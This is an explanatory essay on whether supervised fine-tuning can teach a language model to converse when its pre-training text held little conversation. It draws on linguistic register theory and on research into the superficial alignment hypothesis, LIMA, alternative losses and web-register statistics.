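# Can supervised fine-tuning teach a language model to converse when its pre-training text held little conversation?

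## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the conversational register

A chat model is a language model that replies to messages. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers train the network further on example prompts and responses. For English, a developer can get by without knowing what each stage contributes, because the web contains an enormous amount of English conversation. But some languages have a written record that consists mostly of news, law and encyclopaedia articles, and some models learn only from old books. Can SFT teach a model to converse when its pre-training text contained hardly any conversation?

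### From continuing a text to answering it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters to make real documents more probable, by minimising the sum of $-\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})$ over all the tokens. Less probable tokens add more to this sum. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

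Pre-training produces a base model, which continues messages rather than answering them. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on the training that follows pre-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Instead of naming Paris, a base model might go on to ask the same thing about Germany and then about Italy. This doesn't answer the prompt, but it is a good continuation because quizzes and worksheets contain many such runs of questions.

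The remedy is to train on text in which replies follow questions. If every example has a user label, a question, a model label and an answer, in that order, the model label becomes a strong cue that an answer comes next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains instruction tuning (SFT on examples of instructions being carried out) this way, as more next-token prediction on better-chosen text. Modern systems use a fixed layout for these labels, called the chat template. It marks each message with a role, normally system, user or assistant, and puts special tokens at the message's start and end. The system message holds standing instructions from the developer. To get a reply, the software ends the text with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the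 message.

Write $x$ for the prompt, including the markers and any earlier messages, and $y$ for the example response. The SFT loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The sum includes only response tokens, so the model reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it. Practitioners call this masking. For example, *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish cybersecurity model with 42 million parameters, in which the tokens of the system and user messages contribute zero gradient. For conversations of several turns, the RLHF Book describes two common choices: training on every assistant message, or training on only the last one with everything before it as context. Either way, the model is not trained to produce the users' messages, which may well be the most colloquial text in the dataset.

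Apart from the mask, the SFT loss is the same as the pre-training loss, so the objective itself doesn't prevent SFT from teaching anything pre-training could have taught. Any limits on SFT must come from how much text it uses, what that text contains, and how small its parameter updates are. For OLMo 2, an open model that the RLHF Book uses as an example, the peak learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller.

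Small updates can still change behaviour quickly. One of the book's exercises fine-tunes the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops. But the base model had already seen a great deal of web text, so the exercise doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect a model that had not.

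Two other kinds of training often come up alongside SFT. Continued pre-training trains an existing model further to predict the next token in plain text, often in a new language. In on-policy training, the model generates its own responses, and training then makes each one more or less probable according to a reward or a preference.

### What a register is

Conversation and news reports use language differently, even when they share a language and a subject. Linguists call this a difference of register. Biber and Conrad, in the standard textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation. They analyze a register by describing its situation, identifying the features that are especially common in it, and explaining what those features do there. In face-to-face conversation, at least two people are present, both have to speak,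 and they mostly discuss their own lives or something in front of them, so "I", "we", "you" and questions are very common. These words and questions are less common in news because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention private feelings.

Conversational wording is scarcer in other registers but not absent, because hardly any register has a word or construction to itself. Registers differ in how often they use each one. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) reports how often people drop the optional "that" in English clauses such as "I thought you did it". In samples of 1,000 such clauses from each register, people dropped it in 86% of cases in conversation, 27% in newspapers and 6% in academic prose. The objects of the verb "have" also differ. In conversation they tend to be "dinner", "a good time" or "no idea", while in informational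 writing they tend to be "effects", "implications" and "roles".

Next-token training teaches a language model how often different forms occur in its training text. A model trained only on academic English would have seen "I thought you did it" now and then, but it would have learned that "I thought that you did it" is the normal form. A model trained on many registers can adjust its predictions to suit the text so far. Problems arise when the situation calls for a register that its training text barely contained.

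English web text contains plenty of exchanges between people, although a forum thread is quite different from a chat between friends. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large English web collection by register. They counted about 314 billion tokens of interactive discussion, mostly forums, and 32 billion of spoken material such as interviews and speeches, compared with 695 billion of informational description. These counts can overlap because a document can carry more than one label.

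Myntti and colleagues also trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on different mixtures of these registers. Including discussion or spoken text at the expense of instructions, description and opinion lowered the average score on standard benchmarks, none of which tested conversation. A developer who filtered data by such scores would therefore have a reason to remove conversation, and in a language with little text to begin with, there may not be much left.

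Register is easy to confuse with language, dialect, style and persona. A language, such as Korean or Swahili, contains many registers. A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, defined by region or class, for example, while a register belongs to a situation, so one person uses several in a day. The two can coincide where people speak a dialect but write a standard language, and the written record then lacks both the dialect and everyday talk. Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or period and serve no particular function in the situation. A persona is a character that a chat model plays. The RLHF Book gives the example of a system message telling the model to answer like a pirate. The model can keep that persona while changing register, from chatting with a shipmate to writing the ship's log.

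The conversational register is the wording and turn structure that people use when they talk or write to each other directly. A model can produce grammatical text in a language without having learned this register. Biber and Conrad note that people sometimes criticise non-native speakers for sounding too much "like a book", and a model trained only on books would probably sound the same way.

### Four parts of chat behaviour

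"Being able to chat" bundles together at least four abilities, and there is no guarantee that a model acquires them together or from the same data:

1. answering a message instead of continuing it;
2. following the instructions in the message;
3. keeping track of turns, which includes who wrote what, what earlier messages settled, and when to stop;
4. wording the reply as a speaker of the language would in conversation.

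Suppose a speaker of Faroese, a North Atlantic language with tens of thousands of speakers, tells a chat model that her brother is coming to dinner and can't stand fish. She then writes, in Faroese, "So what should I make him? Just give me one dish." The four invented replies below, translated into English, each get one thing wrong.

| Reply | What fails |
|---|---|
| "And what about dessert? I've only got rhubarb in the house." | Answering. The text carries on her message as if she were still writing. |
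| "Lamb soup would be lovely. So would roast chicken, or meatballs." | Following instructions. She asked for one dish. |
| "Fry him some cod. It's quick and everybody likes it." | Keeping track of turns. Her earlier message ruled out fish. |
| "Lamb soup constitutes a suitable meal for the aforementioned guest." | Wording. The advice is fine, but nobody talks like this about dinner. |

The last failure is the easiest to miss. A test that checked only the content of the reply would give it full marks, and so would a developer who couldn't read Faroese. It is also the failure to expect from a model whose Faroese came from statutes and newspapers. (Fine-tuning on translated conversations could produce a different oddity, translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text.)

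Turn-taking may transfer between languages more easily than wording does. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* describes a study of conversation in ten languages, in which each language's average gap between turns was within 200 milliseconds of a common value. Sign languages show similar timing. This evidence comes from speech and signing, and written text has no such gaps. Still, if turn-taking works similarly everywhere, a model that has learned it from English may not need to learn it again for Faroese, although English text cannot teach it how Faroese speakers word a casual suggestion.

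In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring the parts of conversational ability separately. They fine-tuned five sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on samples of 10,000 conversations from each of three chat datasets. They then had GPT-4 score the replies for turn taking, recognition of the user's intent, rhetorical structure and reference (whether the reply keeps straight who and what the conversation is about). The same kind of fine-tuning produced very different results in models of different sizes. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, turn taking rose from 1.82 to 7.25 and intent recognition from 1.75 to 7.56. In the smallest, with 160 million, the two scores reached only 2.29 and 1.65.

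However, the four scores were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues point out that the abilities may really improve together, or that GPT-4, which gave all four scores in one response, may have been recording a single overall impression. The second possibility seems serious. Pythia also can't be used to test what happens when pre-training text contains little conversation, because the Pile, its pre-training collection, includes film subtitles and chat logs.

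### Two strengths of the claim, two senses of "lacked"

Some sceptics hold that SFT cannot teach a model to converse if its pre-training text lacked conversation. Others hold the weaker view that it can, but that the model will need more example conversations, sound less natural, or break down outside the situations covered in training.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states a general version of the strong form, that later training is "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". Its argument starts from an experiment in which fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning level with that of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. On this argument, so few examples could hardly have taught reasoning from nothing, so the pre-trained network must already have had the ability, and the examples gave it a format. (The superficial alignment hypothesis applies the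 same idea to nearly everything a chat model does.) This is a sensible reading of how a little fine-tuning can be enough when the ability is already there, but the experiment can't show that a lot of fine-tuning would fail when the ability is missing, because it didn't test a model that lacked it.

Developers' descriptions don't settle the matter either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on one of Nvidia's models, lists conversational ability among the "foundational capabilities" that SFT gives the model. This is probably a loose way of saying that the model converses after SFT and didn't before, which both camps accept. Taken literally, though, it contradicts the strong form.

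The two forms also require different evidence. One clear case of a model that learned to converse from SFT alone would disprove the strong form. Testing the weak form requires comparisons, ideally between models that received the same fine-tuning after different pre-training. The weaknesses it predicts can be hard to trace to one cause. *VectraYX-Nano* reports that when examples of software tool use were mixed into SFT from the start, replies shaped like JSON, a data format for programs, overwhelmed the model's chat behaviour. The schedule was then rebuilt so that the first pass contained only conversation. The chat behaviour was fragile, but this episode alone doesn't show whether that was due to the pre-training text, the tiny network or the mixture of examples.

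The answer also depends on what "lacked" means. It could mean that the pre-training text held no conversation in any language, and the nearest real cases to that are models built from historical text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pre-trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. One collection of digitised library books makes up 97.7% of that text. The part labelled as dialogues comes to 0.67 million tokens, about one in 80,000. The corpus also holds 193 million tokens of parliamentary debate and 39 million of court proceedings, and characters in its novels often talk to each other. But it doesn't hold anything much like a person typing a request and getting a helpful answer.

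In the other sense, the model has read plenty of conversation, but none in the language it is meant to converse in. Developers who work on smaller languages are usually in this position. They take a model that has read a great deal of English, continue its pre-training on whatever text the target language has, and then fine-tune it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the roles of these two stages for a model aimed at Indian languages: continued pre-training makes the base model fluent, and SFT then teaches it to follow requests, keep up a conversation and use the language and script the user asked for.

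The strong form requires very different things of fine-tuning in the two cases. A model trained on text up to 1913 would have to learn all four parts of chat behaviour from its fine-tuning examples, or from whatever it could learn from parliamentary debates and Dickens. A model trained on the English web may already have the first three, and would then mainly need the examples to teach it the fourth, which is how speakers of the language phrase things to each other.

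## Bringing out a behaviour versus teaching a new one

Example conversations can show a model that the developer wants it to chat, and can also teach it how people chat. A model that has read millions of chats may need only the first, so a few examples could be enough. A model that has read none must also learn casual vocabulary and phrasing from the examples, and a thousand conversations would be a very small sample of how a whole community talks.

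### A base model as a mixture of registers

The difference becomes exact if one pictures a base model as a mixture of registers. After reading a prompt $x$, the model gives each register $r$ a weight $p(r\mid x)$, the probability that the text belongs to that register. Each register also has contents $p(y\mid x,r)$, the probabilities of the possible continuations $y$ within it. The overall prediction adds these up:

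$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

Given the earlier prompt "What is the capital of France?", the model may put most of its weight on quizzes, whose contents make another question likely, and a little on forums, whose contents make "Paris" likely. Fine-tuning could bring out the behaviour of answering just by moving weight from quizzes to forums. If no register in the mixture made "Paris" likely after such a question, fine-tuning would have to teach the behaviour by changing the contents of a register.

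Moving weight can take remarkably little evidence. Suppose that conversation starts with a weight of 0.001, and that each token of a chat is 1.5 times as probable in the conversational register as in the rest of the mixture. By Bayes' rule, every token then multiplies the odds on conversation by 1.5, so after $n$ tokens the weight $w_n$ satisfies

$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n}=1.5^{\,n}\times\frac{0.001}{0.999}$$

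The weight is about 0.05 after 10 tokens, about 0.5 after 17, and above 0.99 by 29, which is a sentence or two. The starting weight has little effect. If it were a thousand times smaller, the number of tokens needed to pass 0.99 would rise only to 46.

So a register that a model has learned well but almost never uses is easy to bring out. The same process doesn't help with a register the model hasn't learned. If a model's best guess at casual Faroese is the language of Faroese statutes, the two registers give every token the same probability. The factor is then 1 instead of 1.5, and the weight stays at 0.001 however long the chat goes on. Even if the weight were forced up to 1, the model would still write in the language of statutes.

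Registers that are rare but not absent fall in between. Dialogues make up about one token in 80,000 of the corpus behind TypewriterLM, the model trained on text up to 1913. If their starting weight were that small, the count would be 40 tokens instead of 29, a negligible difference. The more serious question is how much a network can learn about dialogue from so little of it.

This is an idealisation and does not describe gradient descent, the procedure by which training changes a network's parameters. The 29 tokens are evidence in the prompt of a fixed model, and fine-tuning on 29 tokens would achieve very little. A network also shares most of its parameters between registers rather than storing each register separately, so a model trained on English chat and Faroese news might produce something like Faroese chat without any in its training data. The mixture cannot represent this transfer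 between registers.

Even in a network that was exactly such a mixture, training wouldn't keep the two jobs apart. For one example, SFT changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x,y)\,\big[\nabla\log p(r\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,r)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the weight of register $r$, and the second improves its contents. The factor in front divides the update among registers according to how well each explains the example. SFT generally does some of both, and the dispute is over how much of a chat model's behaviour comes from each.

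### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known case that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already learned in pre-training. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 400 came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer forums), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, so they removed forum answers written in the first person and wrote their own responses in a single helpful tone.

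Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with the chat models of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. Those two chatbots are now outdated, so the comparison with Alpaca 65B, which started from the same LLaMA network as LIMA, is more useful today. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca's training set had 52,000 examples.

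To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In terms of the mixture, pre-training supplies the components and fine-tuning changes the mixture weights. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and adding more of the same kind should help little. They tested this on a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave the model's answers, but using more varied prompts and better-written responses did.

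Each of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples consisted of a single prompt and a single response. The model could still hold a conversation of sorts and referred back to earlier messages, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA again, adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples. They had written ten of the dialogues and adapted the other twenty from Stack Exchange comment threads.

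| | 1,000 single-turn examples | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed replies | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

Ten conversations per model is a tiny sample, but 15 failures against 1 is not a subtle difference. It is very hard to believe that 30 dialogues taught a network from scratch what a follow-up question is, or that "it" in one message can refer to an essay two messages back. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the ability came from pre-training and that the dialogues invoked it, and for this model they were surely right. (Developers have since reused the idea for quite different models, with a History-LIMA for historical text and the English LIMA examples as a first stage for Norwegian.)

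### Following instructions without seeing any

If the contents are already there, the examples might not even need to show questions with their answers. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this with response tuning, which trains a base model on the responses alone. The loss is the SFT loss with the prompt $x$ deleted:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

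This method trains the model on good answers without their questions, so it can learn what an assistant's text looks like but not which answer belongs to which question. Even so, Hewitt and colleagues report that the response-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a later Meta model, won 43.3% of its comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned version. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

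The link between question and answer must therefore have come from pre-training. Hewitt and colleagues found it in base models by comparing the probability that a model gave to the right response with the probability it gave to a response written for some other instruction. The base models ranked the right response higher about as often as the instruction-tuned models did, but they didn't produce such responses when left to continue a text freely.

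Narrow training data worked too, though less well. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned only to write poems from their titles won 23.7% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. It followed many other kinds of instructions without answering in verse. The narrowly tuned models kept to the style of their training data only when a request resembled that data.

In their most extreme experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left the base model untrained and multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of three handwritten rules. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The combination won only about 24% of its comparisons, but the rules contain no information about how to answer anything, so whatever made the winning answers good was in the base model.

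This is very clear evidence of selection, but it covers only answering and following instructions, which are two of the four parts of chat behaviour. These base models already wrote fluent English, so none of the experiments tested whether fine-tuning on so little data could teach a way of talking.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that people's preferences between chatbot answers are a poor measure of ability. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, and measured accuracy on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

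$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. The law must eventually fail because accuracy can't pass 100%, but within the range tested there was no sign of the early plateau that LIMA would suggest. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics or coding.

They also fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the two sets of answers with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. This is a reason to treat every win rate in this section with some suspicion.

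Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to reason better, or the models may have slowly got better at applying abilities they already had, a possibility the researchers mention.

Their experiment with new facts is harder to explain away. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the Llama 3 8B base model's training text ends, and fine-tuned models on a question and answer about each. The base model's accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. That might be memorisation, so they also asked questions that used the new fact as one step, such as "Who is the father of the artist with 2023's most-streamed song on Spotify?" Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and a version first trained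 on multi-step questions about older facts went from 27% to 55%. When the base model was instead given the same events as plain text in continued pre-training, it reached only 35% on the direct questions and 16% on the multi-step ones.

So SFT can teach a model facts that it could not have learned in pre-training. This counts against any claim that pre-training sets an absolute limit, though it does not refute Zhou and colleagues, who wrote "almost entirely". A hundred facts, however, are much less to learn than a register.

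Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to divide the effects of fine-tuning into a shallow part and a deep part. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, through many layers of processing. A final matrix $W$ then converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the Llama 2 base model except this last step and trained a correction to it, $\Delta W$, to imitate the predictions of the finished chat model:

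$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

The correction can change which tokens the model is likely to output, but not how it processes the text beforehand. It fully reproduced the chat model's avoidance of toxic and harmful answers. On average, it also recovered 78% of the chat model's gain on a test of truthfulness and 58% of its gain on school mathematics.

In one problem about a bakery, the corrected base model copied the chat model's style, opening with "To find the total cost" and working out each item in turn. But it then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894, while the chat model got the correct total of $694. Consistent with this, the base and chat models disagreed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the correction removed almost all of the disagreement there. More disagreement remained later in the response.

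Zhou and colleagues thought that nearly everything fine-tuning does is style, and their critics replied that reasoning takes more, but both sides agree that style is the easy part. They all worked in English, where a base model has already seen every style an assistant might need. A model trained on a language whose written record is law and news hasn't seen conversational style. It would have to learn thousands of small facts that look like mere format only when a model already knows them, such as which verb people use for frying fish, what they shorten, and how they soften a suggestion.

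### The hypothesis measured in bits

Part of this disagreement arises because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed measure, so each side can interpret the other's experiment in its own way. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with a length in bits.

They define a task $T$ by a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S(x,y)$ that scores output $y$ for input $x$. The score of a computer program $P$ is its average on inputs drawn from that distribution:

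$$\text{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[S(x,P(x))]$$

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is then the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

The program has to be self-contained. One that solved 90% of school word problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to include an understanding of English as well as the arithmetic. Now let the program use the parameters of a trained model, $\theta$, free of charge. The shortest program that reaches $\delta$ with this help, written $P_\theta$, gives the conditional complexity:

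$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The saving, $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)\le b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits is enough. Their version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pre-trained model is $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with $b$ relatively small and $\delta$ relatively high.

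This fits the mixture well, because an instruction to use a register the model has already learned can be very short, while a program that has to supply the register's contents will be long.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers built working programs and measured their lengths, which are upper limits on the shortest length. Some programs held a prompt with a few worked examples, some held a small set of extra parameters to add to the model, and others held a compressed training set and fine-tuned the model on it before answering. The lengths did not include software libraries.

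The model itself compressed the text, using about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$, so text to which the model assigns a low probability takes more space. The same thousand Faroese conversations would therefore make a longer program for a model that had never read casual Faroese than for one that had.

The programs for English tasks were very short. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the open model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three pre-trained models in the study scored above 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

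Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. They used two benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval; the latter tests instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Before pre-training, when Olmo 3 7B's parameters were random, the best score any program got from it was 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. The IFEval score is probably so high because gibberish can satisfy an instruction such as "use no commas". After pre-training, the best scores were 67.6% on GSM8K and 68.5% on IFEval.

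Reaching those best scores sometimes took a long program. It took about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, levelled off on GSM8K only at about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. A program that long is hardly a superficial adjustment. Post-training, which means SFT and any training that follows it, raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. For both post-trained models, programs longer than 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, brought hardly any further improvement. Some of this may come from practice on the benchmarks' tasks, because the post-training data of both models included training examples for both benchmarks.

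The new definition answers some earlier objections. The steady gains from more data that Raghavendra and colleagues found no longer contradict the hypothesis, because a short program can reach a good score even if the last few points take a lot of information. Training only the final layer, as Chen and colleagues did, turned out to produce programs that were neither short nor accurate, so a behaviour that this method fails to recover is not necessarily deep.

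But the hypothesis has also become much weaker. It is now the claim that a pre-trained model needs little added to it to perform many tasks, with no list of those tasks and no fixed value of $b$ or $\delta$. It could be true even if casual conversation in Faroese were an exception. Testing for that exception would require measuring $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ for that task in two models, only one of them pre-trained on casual Faroese. The difference would be how much more fine-tuning has to supply to the other model.

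### A test from the training objective

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, came closer to testing selection in languages that a model barely knows, although this wasn't their main purpose. They compared the ordinary SFT loss for a token, $-\log p$, with simply minimising $-p$. Both make the example's tokens more probable, but the sizes of the updates differ:

$$\nabla(-p)=p\,\nabla(-\log p)$$

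Minimising $-p$ thus multiplies each token's gradient by the token's own probability. The update for a token with probability 0.9 is nearly as large as before, while the update for one with probability 0.01 is a hundred times smaller. Training with $-p$ therefore mostly reinforces tokens that the model already gave high probability and has little effect on unlikely ones.

The comparison is therefore a rough test of whether the examples bring out a behaviour the model already has or teach it a new one. If they only bring out a behaviour, neglecting the unlikely tokens should do little harm, and it might even help, since some of those tokens are mistakes or quirks of whoever wrote the example. Neglecting them should do more harm if the examples have to teach something, because the unlikely tokens contain what the model has yet to learn.

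The results followed this pattern across very different tasks. On mathematics, where the models gave the training tokens an average probability of around 0.8 before fine-tuning, $-p$ did much better than the ordinary loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, averaged 32.75% on five benchmarks with $-p$ and 17.00% with the ordinary loss. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles that spell out words in large letters drawn with keyboard characters, where the average probability was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.2% exact matches with the ordinary loss and stayed at zero with $-p$.

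In English instruction tuning, the version trained with $-p$ did better against the ordinary version as model size increased, winning 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Fine-tuning seems to rely more on selecting existing behaviours in models that learned more from pre-training.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each of their two base models on 95,000 instruction examples in seven languages that the models had hardly seen. They tested each model on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The scores are percentages.

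| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, base | $-p$ | $-\log p$ | Qwen2.5 7B, base | $-p$ | $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 11.1 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 20.6 | 24.8 |
| Telugu | 5.0 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Nepali | 12.3 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| Swahili | 4.1 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 19.9 |
| Wolof | 3.7 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| Yoruba | 7.4 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
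| Zulu | 6.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Average | 7.1 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 16.2 |

The ordinary loss gave better results than $-p$ in every language with both models, although the margin was only 0.2 points for Qwen in Wolof. Training with $-p$ left Llama worse in Telugu, and Qwen worse in Zulu, than no fine-tuning. On average, the improvement from $-p$ was about half that from the ordinary loss for Llama and two thirds for Qwen. Sharpening existing tendencies evidently helped in these languages, and learning from unlikely tokens added to the improvement.

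However, these scores are very low. MMLU-ProX questions have up to ten options, so guessing would get roughly 10%. Most of the base models scored below that, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer, and part of the improvement may just come from learning to name an option. The test also involves no conversation, so a model could answer every Zulu question correctly and still be unable to chat in Zulu.

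The ordinary loss can also win on a task the model already does well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on an English science quiz on which it already scored 82%. With correct labels in the training data, the ordinary loss reached 95.0% and $-p$ reached 93.4%. When they corrupted some of the labels, the ordinary loss fell to 27.0%, while $-p$ still reached 91.6%. The comparison therefore depends on how clean the examples are as well as how much the model had learned beforehand. Still, the consistent result across seven languages is what one would expect if fine-tuning had to teach the model something there.

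### What the base models had already read

The evidence for selection doesn't cover models pre-trained on little conversation. LIMA, response tuning and the half-kilobyte programs all started from base models trained on enormous amounts of English web text, including forum discussions. LIMA's base model, LLaMA, was even pre-trained on Stack Exchange, the source of 400 of LIMA's 1,000 examples and most of its 30 added dialogues.

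The experiments therefore can't show what happens when the pre-training text lacks conversation. The networks with random parameters come closest, and they did terribly, but they had no grammar or vocabulary either, so their failure has no particular connection with conversation. A proper test would compare a model that learned a language well from text with hardly any conversation with one whose text had plenty. Making such a pair requires controlling the pre-training text, which is far more affordable with small models.

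## What small models learn from conversational and non-conversational text

To vary how much conversation a model's training text contains, researchers first have to identify it. Web collections contain billions of pages, so people label a sample and a classifier trained on that sample labels the rest.

### How much of the web is conversation

The best-known English sample is the Corpus of Online Registers of English, which *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes as nearly 50,000 web texts in eight main registers. The most relevant registers here are interactive discussion and spoken text. HPLT, a European project that publishes web text in almost 200 languages, uses a classifier trained on similar labels in several languages. The classifier scores each document for each register and assigns every label whose score passes a threshold.

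The labels are useful but rough. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, report an F1 score of 77% on the five languages the classifier was trained on and 66% on eleven others. F1 falls both when a classifier misses a label and when it assigns a wrong one. People find the task hard too. Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the English Web*, note that some documents have no clear register and that annotators agree relatively little.

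In HPLT's English text, 6.5% of documents were labeled only as interactive discussion and 0.2% only as spoken text. Informational description accounted for 27.1%, and narrative, which covers news and blogs, for 18.1%. Another 23.6% had more than one label, and some of those presumably include discussion.

The web holds more conversation than this. Burchell and colleagues set their text extractor to leave out readers' comments. For the cleaned version of the collection, they also discarded documents under 500 characters and those whose segments averaged fewer than five words. Such rules remove menus and spam, but they may also remove chat, because people write short lines there too. Myntti and colleagues avoided the cleaned version in their experiments because cleaning might affect some registers more than others.

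Web text in smaller languages looks very different from web text in English. For the next release of the collection, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) labelled text in 104 languages with a retrained classifier. Narrative, especially news reports, was usually the most common register. It made up 84% of documents in Nepali, 81% in Odia and 77% in Somali, but only 27% in German and Czech, where advertising and other persuasive text was more common. In 25 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents came from Bible websites. In Bemba, a language of Zambia, the share rounded to 100%.

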